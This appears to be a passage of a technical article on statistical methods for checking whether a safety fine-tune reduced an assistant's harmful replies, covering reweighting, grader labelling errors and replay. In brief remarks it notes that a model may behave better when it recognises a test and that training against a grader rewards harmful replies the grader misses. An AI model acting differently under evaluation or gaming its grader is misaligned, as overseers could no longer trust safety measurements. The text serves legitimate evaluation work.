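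Kitagawa's averages can hide a disagreement between the results from the two request mixes. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) tested how much the results depend on which group serves as the reference. In each of 139 subsets of data on intensive-care patients, they decomposed the difference in death rates between men and women twice, once with each sex as the reference. With linear regression, at least one component changed sign in 27 subsets, but the reversal was statistically significant at the 5% level in only 2. With TabPFN, a pretrained transformer, signs changed in 76 subsets, significantly in 19 of them. Flexible models therefore don't remove the problem and seem to make it more common.

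The altered example, in which the benign rate rises to 25, shows this kind of reversal. Its rate effect is +4.3 on the old mix and −6.2 on the new one. Kitagawa's average of the two is −1.0, which makes it look as if the fine-tune did almost nothing. Quintero and colleagues therefore object to averaging and recommend always reporting both directions.

In a comparison of models before and after a safety fine-tune, the mix effect is less likely to change sign, because both models will almost certainly respond harmfully to severe requests more often than to benign ones. Similarly, in the hospital data, the part due to patients' characteristics changed sign in only 11 of the 139 subsets with linear regression, perhaps because most risk factors raise mortality in both sexes.

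### Many variables and free text

The small table of three severity strata leaves out other differences between requests, such as topic, language, plan and wording. Seegmiller and Preum explain that shifts in free text are hard to measure because nobody knows the underlying distribution of possible texts, so analysts have to rely on proxies. They can sort requests by known properties such as topic or toxicity, but this can miss unforeseen changes. They can also convert each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare the embeddings from the two periods.

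Even when requests are described by many features or by embeddings, a developer can estimate the old model's harm rate on the after period's requests. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this by weighting, by regression, or by combining the two. Each method should recover the 169.2 in the running example.

The first method weights the old model's replies so that the requests behind them resemble those of the after period:

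1. Pool the requests from both periods, and label those from the before period 0 and those from the after period 1.
2. Train a classifier to estimate $\beta(x)$, the probability that a request with features $x$ comes from the after period.
3. Give each request from the before period the weight $w(x) = \frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} \cdot \frac{n_0}{n_1}$, where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of requests from the two periods.
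4. Take the weighted average of the harm labels on the old model's replies, and compare it with the new model's observed rate.

With 100,000 requests from each period, the pooled data contain 1,000 severe requests from before and 2,000 from after. A good classifier gives a severe request a two-thirds probability of coming from the after period, so its weight is 2. Borderline requests get a weight of 1.5 and benign ones 0.97, and the weighted harm rate is 169.2. The last factor in the formula corrects for different sample sizes. If the developer had collected twice as many requests from the after period, the probability for a severe request would be 0.8 and the odds 4, but the factor of one half would keep the weight at 2.

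The weights depend on the classifier's exact probabilities, so a classifier that usually guesses the right period can still give wrong weights. Of the requests to which it gives a probability of 0.7, about 70% should come from the after period. Errors in probabilities near 1 change the weights most. With equal numbers of requests from the two periods, a probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49, and 0.99 gives 99. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues suggest calibrating the probabilities on separate data. They also recommend estimating the final rate on data that wasn't used to train the classifier. In an application to wages, they used 40% of the data for fitting, 10% for calibration and 50% for the estimate.

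The second method is outcome regression. Using only data from the before period, the developer fits a model that predicts the probability that the old assistant's reply to a given request is harmful. The developer then applies the model to every request from the after period and averages the predictions. If severity is the only feature, the predictions are 10, 1,000 and 5,000 per 100,000, and their average on the new mix is again 169.2. Because harmful replies are rare, a regression can fit ordinary traffic very well and still be badly wrong about severe requests, where much of the harm occurs.

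Doubly robust estimation combines the two. Let $g(x)$ be the regression's prediction and $Y$ the harm label, 1 or 0. The estimate is

$$E_1[g(X)] + E_0\big[w(X)\,(Y - g(X))\big]$$

where $E_1$ is an average over the after period and $E_0$ an average over the before period. The first term is the regression estimate. The second takes the regression's errors on the old model's actual replies, weights them to match the new mix and adds them back.

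If the regression wrongly predicts 4,000 for severe requests instead of 5,000, the first term is 149.2, which is 20 too low. In the before period, severe requests make up 1% of traffic, have a weight of 2 and exceed the prediction by 1,000. The second term is therefore 0.01 × 2 × 1,000 = 20, which brings the estimate to the correct value of 169.2. If the regression is right and the weights are wrong, the regression's errors average zero within each stratum, so the weights make no difference. If both are wrong, say with a severe weight of 1.5 instead of 2, the estimate is 164.2, which is 5 too low. With the same mistakes, regression alone would be off by 20 and weighting alone by about 25.

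Quintas-Martinez and colleagues checked this in simulations where they knew the true answer. When they left necessary terms out of either the regression or the classifier, the combined method did as well as whichever model was still correct. When they left necessary terms out of both, its error was significantly larger than with correct models. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, an economics paper from 2025, proposes the same three approaches for Kitagawa and Oaxaca-Blinder decompositions. For a developer with many features, the doubly robust estimate is probably the best default, though it can't correct for a feature that neither model includes, such as a user's unstated intent.

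### How much of the sample survives

Weighting costs precision, because a few heavily weighted replies can dominate the average. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which equals the actual sample size when all weights are equal and shrinks as they become more uneven. If the weights depend only on the stratum, the fraction that survives is $1 / \sum_s (p_{1s}^2 / p_{0s})$. For the running example this is 1 / (0.891 + 0.090 + 0.040), or about 98%, so the adjustment costs almost nothing.

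Suppose that severe requests grow from 0.1% to 5% of traffic and all other requests form one stratum. Each severe request from the before period then gets a weight of 50, and the fraction becomes 1 / (2.5 + 0.903), or about 29%.

An effective sample size of 29% still overstates the precision of the estimate, because the formula ignores how harm is distributed across strata. In the running example, the old model's harm rates are 5,000 per 100,000 for severe requests and 50 per 100,000 for all others combined. Of 100,000 graded replies from the before period, 100 answer severe requests, and about 5 of those are harmful. After weighting, these five replies account for 84% of the estimated harm rate. The standard error is 37% of the estimate, compared with an expected 11% for 29,000 equally weighted replies. A developer should therefore count the harmful replies in each stratum as well as calculate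 the effective sample size. Grading more severe conversations is often an easy remedy, since the logs hold many more than the graders have read.

### Requests that occur in only one period

Grading more replies doesn't help when one period has no replies to a given type of request. Suppose the developer adds image uploads in the after period. They make up 4% of the new traffic, and the new model gives 1,000 harmful replies per 100,000 image requests. The other 96% has the same mix and rates as before, so the overall rate is 169.9 per 100,000.

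A classifier will identify the image requests as belonging to the after period, but the weights apply to the old model's replies, none of which were to image requests. Any weighted average therefore describes only the other 96% of the new requests. A regression will produce a prediction for images, but only by extrapolating from text, which Quintas-Martinez and colleagues advise against unless there is good reason to trust the regression's form. Without such an assumption, the old model's rate of harmful replies to image requests could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so its rate on the full new mix could be anywhere from 162 to 4,162 per 100,000.

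These requests are best reported separately. *Advancing Distribution Decomposition Methods Beyond Common Supports* (2024), a study of racial wealth gaps, splits a gap into a part for people with counterparts in the other group and separate terms for those without. In this example, the assistant's overall rate rose by 70.4. Among requests with counterparts, the rate effect is −26.9 and the mix effect is +62.7, as before. The image requests, which have no counterparts, add a third term equal to their share times the difference between their rate and the rate for other requests: 0.04 × (1,000 − 135.4), or +34.6. This term measures how much the image requests raised the overall rate, but it is not evidence about whether the fine-tune made responses to them safer.

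In practice many requests are merely rare in one period, and the developer needs a rule for how much they should count. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid a sharp cut-off by comparing performance on a shared distribution. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the frequencies of a type of input in the two populations, its frequency in the shared distribution is

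$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

This distribution gives high probability only to inputs that are common in both populations, and zero to inputs missing from either. To estimate performance on it, the method trains a classifier to tell the two populations apart. When the samples are of equal size, it weights each example by the probability that the example came from the other population. These weights never exceed 1, so a single example can't dominate the estimate as it can with the weights described earlier.

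For the invented assistant, the shared mix is 93.8% benign, 4.8% borderline and 1.3% severe. The old model scores 124.5 on it and the new model 99.6. The rise of 35.9 then has three parts:

| Step | Harm rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, from the old mix to the shared mix | 99.5 to 124.5 | +25.0 |
| Shared mix, from the old model to the new one | 124.5 to 99.6 | −24.9 |
| New model, from the shared mix to the new mix | 99.6 to 135.4 | +35.8 |

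Using the shared mix makes the estimate more precise but changes which requests the models are compared on. When severe requests grow from 0.1% to 5%, the effective sample size on the shared mix is above 95% of the actual one in both periods. However, neither model served that mix, and only about 0.2% of its requests are severe, so a developer learns little about how the models compare on the traffic the new model now handles.

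Cai and colleagues designed their method for a single prediction model used in two populations. In one test, a model that predicted employment from census data was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they had trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The decomposition attributed a substantial part of the loss to the middle step, meaning that people with the same recorded features had different outcomes in the two states. This happened because the researchers had deliberately left education out of the data. When they included it in a new model, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

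When the model is fixed, any difference in the middle step must come from changes outside the model. When the model changes too, the arithmetic still works, but the middle step combines the effect of the fine-tune with everything else that changed for requests with the same recorded features. For instance, if severe requests became more explicit, the extra harm would appear in this step and look like a fault of the new model. Cai and colleagues could treat a missing feature as a clue, but for the developer it is a source of confounding. To read −24.9 as the effect of the fine-tune, the developer must again assume exchangeability or have both models answer the same requests.

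### Attributing the change to particular features

Other methods try to divide a change in performance among individual features. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Here the contributors are parts of the process that generates the data, such as the distribution of topics. The method switches the parts from their old state to their new one in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. With only two parts, the model's rates and the request mix, this is Kitagawa's two-component formula.

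With more factors, the analyst has to know which ones affect which. Zhang and colleagues give an example where a simple model's performance changes by the same amount whether the shift began in the input or in the outcome, so no one can tell from performance alone which explanation is right. Their method therefore requires a known causal graph, and it also requires the two populations to overlap. A developer who wants to divide a mix effect between "more new users" and "more medical questions" must first decide whether the new users caused the increase in medical questions.

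The method in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) does not require a full causal graph. It scores a feature by how much of the variation in performance changes across strata the feature explains, much as $R^2$ measures how well a regression fits, and it provides confidence intervals. These scores could help a safety team find where a fine-tune worked unevenly. Methods of this kind call for some caution, because popular ways of dividing a difference among features can attribute it to the wrong ones, as stated in the title of *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025).

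All of these methods explain the performance of one fixed model. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) allows the model to change. It derives an upper limit on how much performance on the old population can change when a developer replaces its model with one trained on newer data. The limit is the sum of the gap between measured and true error for each of the two models, the distance between the models' outputs, and a penalty for the shift in inputs. In a test with 20 candidate updates to an image classifier, a score based on the last two terms had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the damage the updates did. The score also separated harmful updates from harmless ones without error at the chosen threshold, though a simple baseline that used the model's confidence came close.

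This could be useful as a warning before a release, when the developer has no fresh labels for the old population. It is much less useful for deciding whether a fine-tune reduced harm, because it limits the size of the change and not its direction. Even when the value is large, the model could be much safer. The theory also assumes that only the inputs shift. Anjidani and colleagues tested it on synthetic data and images, not on a chatbot's replies.

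### Choosing strata and checking the adjustment

*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) notes that grouping logged interactions into classes assumes that everything within a class is equivalent. This assumption fails when the strata are too coarse. Suppose half of the severe requests in the before period state a plan explicitly and half only hint at one. The old model's harm rates are 8,000 and 2,000, which average 5,000. The new model cuts both by 20%, to 6,400 and 1,600. If explicit requests grow to 70% of the severe stratum, the new model's severe rate is 4,960, and the fine-tune seems to have done almost nothing for the people most at risk. The overall rate standardised to the old mix then falls by 10% instead of 20%.

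Splitting the strata further solves this but soon leaves some of them empty. Ten topics, twelve languages, four plans and two user types (new and returning) make 960 combinations within the severe stratum. The before period has 1,000 graded severe replies, or about one per combination. Most combinations would show a harm rate of zero, and many would have replies in only one period.

Splitting a group of requests in two does little for the overall comparison unless the parts differ in harm rate and their shares have changed. The developer can form strata by training a regression on older conversations to predict harm from many features of the request, then grouping requests into bands of predicted risk, each wide enough to contain a reasonable number of harmful replies. These bands reflect the old model's weaknesses, so the developer should give a separate stratum to any type of request that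 the fine-tune could have led the model to handle worse. The developer should also fix the strata before looking at the new model's results, because trying several sets makes it easy to end up with the most flattering one.

Several checks can show that an adjustment has failed. After weighting, the before period should match the after period on features that the developer did not use to build the weights, such as message length or time of day. A second classifier, trained on the weighted data, should be unable to distinguish the two periods. The old requests' weights should average about 1. If they average 0.8, the classifier that produced them is badly calibrated or part of the new traffic has no counterpart in the old. The developer can also measure similarity within a stratum with the MAUVE score. If severe requests from the two periods are much less alike than two random samples of severe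 requests, the stratum is probably too coarse.

A classifier that separates the periods almost perfectly is a bad sign. Given the full text of each request, it may rely on mentions of Christmas, a football result or the name of a new product. These reveal the date but have little to do with harm, and they lead to enormous weights for the few old requests that resemble new ones. The developer should retrain the classifier on features that plausibly affect harm, such as severity, topic and language. If it still separates the periods almost perfectly, the traffic has changed too much for the logs to support a comparison.

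Comparing the three estimates can also reveal problems. In the running example, weighting, regression and the doubly robust method all give 169.2. If they gave 140, 210 and 170 on real data, at least one of the underlying models would be wrong or the sample too small. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because all three methods use the same list of features and would all miss the same omitted one. The developer can check for omitted features by applying the procedure to two months in which the same model was in service. The adjusted rates should then be equal apart from chance, and a gap larger than chance would explain gives a rough idea of how much the adjustment leaves uncorrected.

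## How labelling errors distort the comparison

Every adjusted harm rate depends on two labels, one for the severity of the request and one for whether the reply was harmful. Graders make mistakes with both. When they mislabel severity, the adjustment removes only part of the effect of the change in requests. Mistakes in the harm label can make a real improvement look smaller or make one appear where there was none.

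### Keeping the reply out of the severity label

A severity classifier that reads the reply can make harm appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose the requests and the harm are the same in both periods. In each, 1,000 of every 100,000 requests are severe and get 50 harmful replies, and the other 99,000 get 49.5. But the new model has started adding a crisis-line number to its replies to 1,000 mildly sad messages, which both models answer harmlessly. The classifier reads the whole exchange and labels these messages severe because of the crisis line.

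The severe stratum now holds 2,000 requests with the same 50 harmful replies, so its harm rate falls from 5,000 to 2,500 per 100,000. The overall rate, standardised to the old mix, falls from 99.5 to 75.0 per 100,000. The unadjusted comparison correctly showed no change, but the adjusted comparison shows a false reduction of 25%.

The same leak can also hide a real improvement. In the extreme case, the classifier labels a request severe exactly when the reply is harmful. The severe stratum then has a harm rate of 100% in both periods and the other strata have a rate of 0%, so the standardised rate stays the same whatever the fine-tune did. In a long conversation, the assistant's earlier replies can also affect the label, which is another reason to sort conversations by the user's first message.

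The developer also has to use the same classifier for both periods. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. The models labelled each request safe, dual-use or unsafe. One model rated 13% of the requests safe, and another 81%. A developer that switched from one of these models to the other between periods would measure a large shift in severity even if the traffic were identical.

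### How much bias noisy severity labels leave

Even a classifier that reads only the request and stays the same throughout mislabels some requests. We can see the effect of these errors by merging the benign and borderline strata of the running example into one, with a harm rate of 50 per 100,000, and assuming that the fine-tune has no effect. Severe requests double from 1% to 2% of traffic. The classifier correctly flags 70% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

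| Requests | Share before | Harm rate before | Share after | Harm rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly severe | 1% | 5,000 | 2% | 5,000 |
| Truly not severe | 99% | 50 | 98% | 50 |
| Flagged as severe | 1.69% | 2,100 | 2.38% | 2,962 |
| Not flagged | 98.31% | 65 | 97.62% | 80 |
| All requests | 100% | 99.5 | 100% | 149.0 |

The developer sees only the last three rows, where the new model looks worse on both flagged and unflagged requests. This happens because each group mixes severe and non-severe requests. Only 41% of flagged requests were truly severe in the before period, compared with 59% in the after period. Standardising on the flag gives the new model a rate of 129.1 on the old mix, 30% above the old model's 99.5. The unadjusted rise was 50%, so the adjustment removed only about 40% of the bias.

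False flags cause much of the distortion because non-severe requests outnumber severe ones by 99 to 1. If the classifier caught 90% of severe requests instead of 70%, the spurious rise would shrink from 30% to 21%. Cutting the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would instead shrink it to 17%, and making both changes would shrink it to 7%.

Current classifiers make many errors. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests two models that label text against a written policy. When the models applied several policies at once, they got every label right on 46% and 44% of items, and OpenAI's internal classifier did so on 52%. On two public data sets, their F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct, was about 80%. In live traffic, a smaller share of flags would probably be correct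 because severe requests are rare.

Adjusting for an imperfect label usually still helps. *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder* (Ogburn and VanderWeele, 2011) proves that when a confounder has two levels, the adjusted estimate lies between the unadjusted estimate and the truth, as it does here. The proof assumes that labelling errors don't depend on the period or the outcome. A label based partly on the reply would violate this assumption. The result holds for comparisons standardised to either period's mix of requests. For other mixes, severity must also affect harm in the same direction under both models, which it almost certainly does.

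The guarantee does not hold with three or more levels. Ogburn and VanderWeele cite work by Brenner showing that adjustment can then increase or even reverse the bias. A developer using benign, borderline and severe strata should therefore check whether a simple split into severe and not severe leads to the same conclusion.

If people label a sample of requests, the developer can estimate the classifier's error rates and correct for them. In the before period, the classifier flags 1,690 of every 100,000 requests. If $S$ of the 100,000 are severe, it should flag $0.7S + 0.01(100{,}000 - S)$. Setting this equal to 1,690 gives $S = 1{,}000$. Of the 99.5 harmful replies, 35.5 follow flagged requests. Solving the same equation with 35.5 in place of 1,690 and 99.5 in place of 100,000 gives 50 harmful replies to severe requests. Dividing 50 by 1,000 recovers the true rate of 5,000 per 100,000. The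 same correction gives 100 harmful replies to 2,000 severe requests in the after period, which is the same rate, so the spurious rise disappears.

Epidemiologists call this the matrix method. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* traces it to Barron in 1977 and credits Greenland and Kleinbaum with extending it to errors that differ between groups. The extension may matter here, because an explicit request is probably easier to flag and more likely to draw a harmful reply. The classifier would then catch a larger share of the severe requests that ended in harm than of those that didn't, even though it never read the replies. To allow for this, people can label requests from harmful and harmless exchanges separately, without seeing how each one ended.

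Without such a sample, the developer can still calculate how much bias would remain under a range of plausible error rates. *Quantitative bias analysis for a misclassified confounder* (Nab, Groenwold and colleagues, 2020) provides formulas and an online tool for this, with a study of blood-pressure treatment as an example.

### Harm labels when harm is rare

Two numbers describe a harm grader's mistakes. Sensitivity, $r$, is the share of harmful replies it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless replies it passes. The false-positive rate, $f$, is one minus the specificity. If the true harm rate is $\theta$, the measured rate is

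$$p = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{r - f}$$

If a grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, and a fine-tune halves the true harm rate from 100 to 50 per 100,000 replies, the measured rate falls by only 24%. Before the fine-tune, the grader catches 90 of the 100 harmful replies and wrongly flags about 100 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so the measured rate is 190. Afterwards, it catches 45 harmful replies and still wrongly flags about 100 harmless ones, so the measured rate is 145. Applying the formula to 190 and 145 gives the true rates of 100 and 50.

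*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles this problem. Each day, Pinterest uses a language model as a grader to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its policies. The paper points out that false positives matter far more than misses when violations are rare. At a true rate of 0.1%, the error rates above inflate the measured rate by 90%, while missing 10% of violations can lower it by only 10%. Pinterest therefore tunes the grader's instructions mainly to reduce false positives.

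It normally reports the uncorrected rate. Its rule of thumb is to apply the correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate or the grader's bias approaches the smallest change the system can reliably detect. In this example, the grader's false-positive rate is more than half the measured rate.

### Whether a shared grader's errors cancel

People often defend before-and-after comparisons by arguing that the same grader judged both models, so its mistakes should cancel. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a grader's blind spots and biases cancel as long as they are the same before and after the change. In support, Kaplan reports that two sets of answers from the same model showed no difference beyond chance.

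That test can't establish the claim. When the true rates are equal, constant errors produce equal measured rates however bad the grader is. To find out what happens when the rates differ, subtract one measured rate from the other:

$$p_1 - p_0 = (r - f)(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

A constant false-positive rate adds nothing to the difference between the two measured rates. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by $r - f$, which is 0.899 for this grader. But both measured rates still include false positives, which distort the percentage change.

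| True harm rate | Grader's errors | Measured rate | Difference | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 50 | None | 100 to 50 | −50 | −50% |
| 100 to 50 | Misses 10% of harmful replies | 90 to 45 | −45 | −50% |
| 100 to 50 | Wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies | 200 to 150 | −50 | −25% |
| 100 to 50 | Both | 190 to 145 | −45 | −24% |
| 100 to 100 | Both, but false positives halve with the new model | 190 to 140 | −50 | −26% |

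Misses distort the absolute difference in harmful-output rates and false positives distort the percentage reduction, so whether errors cancel depends on which figure the developer publishes. Kaplan's own study shows the milder problem, misses. Its grader for medical advice caught 77% of known-harmful answers and flagged none of the correct ones, which lowers every measured rate without changing the percentage comparison. Harmful advice was also common in that study, reaching 54% in one model, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would hardly matter there. The same rate matters a great deal in live traffic, where harmful outputs are much rarer.

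Labelling errors tend to make a change in harmful outputs look smaller than it is if the error rates are the same in both periods. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains that in clinical trials, too, misclassifying a yes-or-no outcome equally in both groups biases the estimate towards no effect. A developer that finds a large reduction despite these errors has probably understated it.

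The last row of the table is more worrying. The harm did not change, but the new model's style, perhaps with more warnings and gentler phrasing, made the grader less likely to flag harmless replies. The grader's specificity rose from 99.90% to 99.95%, and the measured harm rate fell by more than it did when harm was actually halved.

A reply's style affects how graders label it. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports a test in which a language model rewrote replies as stories. The rewriting barely changed human judgments of whether the replies were harmful, but the share of harmful replies missed rose by 24 percentage points for one safety grader, 20 for another and 12 for a third. A fourth became slightly stricter. If such a shift cut a grader's sensitivity from 90% to 66%, the grader would catch about 27% fewer harmful replies from a new model that was as harmful as the old one. The risk is greatest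 when the developer used the same grader to train the new model, because the training then rewards any reply the grader passes, including harmful ones.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether a grader's errors cancel when it scores both models being compared. Two language models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam with known answers, and two other models graded them. On biology, the first model's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than the second's. The graders scored the first model about 12 points lower than the second because they were much worse at judging the first model's answers. Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of error rates moved the estimated gap further from the true one, to −33 and −22 points.

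The task was judging correctness rather than harm, and the two models came from different companies. The old and new versions of one assistant are probably more alike than those two models. But a safety fine-tune deliberately changes how the assistant handles sensitive requests, where the grader's judgment matters most.

A change in requests can also alter the grader's overall error rate. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies to severe requests and 0.05% of harmless replies to other requests. Its overall false-positive rate is then about 0.1% when severe requests make up 1% of traffic, and 0.15% when they make up 2%. The developer should therefore correct the harm rate for grader errors within each stratum before standardising.

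Jailbreaks may need their own stratum. The grader for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) judged 16.4% of hazardous replies safe and 37.9% of safe replies hazardous. With those error rates, if the true share of hazardous replies fell from 20% to 10%, the measured share would fall from 47% to 42%. The benchmark grades each system against a fixed reference to offset some of the shared error, but according to the paper, the error may not cancel in every comparison.

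### When the grader or the policy changes

Months can pass between the two periods, and in that time the developer may replace the grader, revise the policy or change the list of harm categories. Any of these changes can move the measured rate by more than a fine-tune does.

Rewording the grader's instructions can be enough to change the measured harm rate. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' replies to 400 harmful test requests and had one grader label them under 12 sets of instructions that all used the same definition of harm. The measured harm rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% on identical replies. For GPT-4.1 it ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%, so a change of wording doesn't affect all models equally. The rate varied most for replies about copyright, by 39.6 percentage points, and didn't vary for those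 about harassment.

Changing the grading model can also change the reported rates. *ASSERT* (2026) examines how measurement choices affect the results of AI audits. Rerunning the same setup changed the reported rates by only a few points, while replacing the grader was the most consistent source of larger changes across four safety concepts. A grader's labels may therefore be consistent across runs and still differ from those of its replacement.

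Graders disagree more about some kinds of harm than others. Raw agreement is a poor measure when nearly all replies are harmless, because two graders that each flag 0.19% of replies at random will agree on 99.6% of all replies. Researchers therefore use statistics such as kappa and alpha, which are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found an alpha of 0.60 among their six graders on the safety of English replies about violence and similar overt harms. Alpha was −0.04 on regulated advice, even though the average pair of graders agreed on 74% of replies. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports higher agreement. Its two graders reached a kappa of 0.67 on whether a reply gave useful help with a harmful request, and one of them reached 0.86 with human labels. A developer can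 probably rely more on automated labels for explicit instructions to do harm than for bad financial or medical advice.

If the grader changed between the two periods, the developer should relabel both with a single grader, keeping its model version, instructions, policy text and harm categories fixed. The developer should mix the replies from the two periods and remove dates and model names. Pinterest keeps its graders' model versions fixed when it can, and periodically relabels older content so that its figures remain comparable. Relabelling works only if the developer has stored the original replies, and privacy rules may limit how long it can keep them. If those replies are no longer available, the developer can at least run the old and new graders on the same current traffic to see how much the switch alone changes the rate.

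Freezing the grader removes differences caused by changes in the grader, but the grader can still respond differently to the two models' styles. Only a comparison with human labels can reveal this.

### Auditing the grader with human labels

The obvious way to correct for the grader's errors is to have people label a random sample of replies from each model, estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, and apply the Rogan-Gladen correction. For rare harms, this takes far more labels than one might expect. Suppose people check 1,000 harmless replies from the old model. On average, the grader will have wrongly flagged one of them. If it flagged none, the corrected harm rate would be 211 per 100,000 instead of 100, and if it flagged two, it would be −11.

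Correcting for labelling errors produced impossible results in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where three of the four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero because specificity was estimated from three human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero and builds its confidence intervals by redrawing the sensitivity and specificity at random 10,000 times, so that the intervals include the uncertainty in both. When the estimated harm rate is zero, a wide interval at least shows how little the audit established.

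Reading only the replies that the grader flagged takes much less work. In the example where harm halves, people would read 190 flagged replies from the old model and 145 from the new one, and would confirm 90 and 45 as harmful, which is the correct 50% reduction. In the example where only the style changed, they would read 190 and 140 and confirm 90 each time, so the false improvement would disappear.

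This audit does not cover the harmful replies that the grader missed, which could have become more common with the new model. Only about 10 of the old model's 99,810 unflagged replies are harmful, so a random sample would find hardly any. The auditors need to sample more heavily where missed harmful replies are likely, such as among replies to severe requests, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If the grader flags nothing, that is not evidence that the model is safe. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated grading in production, describes a batch in which the grader's measured rate was zero, and explains that no correction can recover the true rate from a measured rate of zero.

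The auditors shouldn't see the grader's verdict, because seeing it makes them more likely to agree with it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines human and automated labels without estimating sensitivity and specificity. As *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, a small set of human labels measures the grader's systematic error, and a large set of automated labels adds precision. The estimated harm rate is

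$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{audit}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{audit}})$$

where $\bar Y_{\text{audit}}$ is the harm rate according to people in a random audit sample, $\hat p_{\text{audit}}$ is the grader's rate on the same replies, and $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ is its rate on the full set. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the automated labels count.

Suppose people label 10,000 of the old model's replies and find 12 harmful, or 120 per 100,000. The grader flagged 22 of the same replies, or 220 per 100,000, but it flags only 190 per 100,000 across the full set. The audit sample seems to contain slightly more than its share of harmful-looking replies, so the estimate should be a little below 120. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 subtracts the full difference of 30 and gives 90. A refinement called PPI++ sets $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For this grader,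 that $\lambda$ is about 0.47, which gives an estimate of 106. If the grader's flags were unrelated to the human labels, the best $\lambda$ would be zero, and the estimate would use only the human labels.

Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction for yes-or-no labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ was the only method to get the direction of the difference right, though it estimated a gap of about 14 points when the true gap was 4.8. PPI++ needs human labels for each model, so an audit of the old model can't replace an audit of the new one. The gain is also modest for rare harms. With the grader in this example, adding automated labels makes a human-labelled audit of 10,000 replies about as informative as one of 17,000 at best.

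Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) for each model, and the difference in J between the models. J can be falsely reassuring when harms are rare. The grader in this example has a J of 0.899, which looks excellent, and the style change that produced a false 26% improvement raised J by only 0.0005. A developer reporting on live traffic should also publish how many of each model's flagged replies people confirmed as harmful.

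## Running both models on the same requests

To adjust logged rates, a developer has to assume that severe requests in both periods were equally likely to draw a harmful output from the same model. Replay doesn't need this assumption, because both models answer the same recorded requests. Anything that makes a request dangerous is then the same for both models, including features that no classifier detects.

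### How a replay works

1. Sample user messages uniformly from the recorded traffic. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix), and delete the original reply and everything after it.
2. Give every prefix to both models. Each should have the tools, settings and standing instructions that it has in service.
3. Have graders label all the replies without knowing which model wrote them.
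4. Compare the two labels for each prefix.

Uniform sampling makes the harm rates apply to ordinary traffic, unlike rates measured on hand-picked hard prompts. It also makes the conversations look real to the model, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in deployment. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or from a test, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional evaluations.

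Comparing replies in pairs makes the result more precise. Suppose that out of 100,000 prefixes, the old model gives harmful replies to 100 and the new model to 80, and that both give harmful replies to 60 of the same prefixes. The difference between the models then depends only on the 40 prefixes where the old model alone gives a harmful reply and the 20 where the new model alone does. The standard error of the difference is about √(40 + 20), or 7.7. With two separate samples of 100,000 requests, it would be about √(100 + 80), or 13.4. The difference of 20 is therefore 2.6 standard errors in the paired comparison but only 1.5 in the unpaired one.

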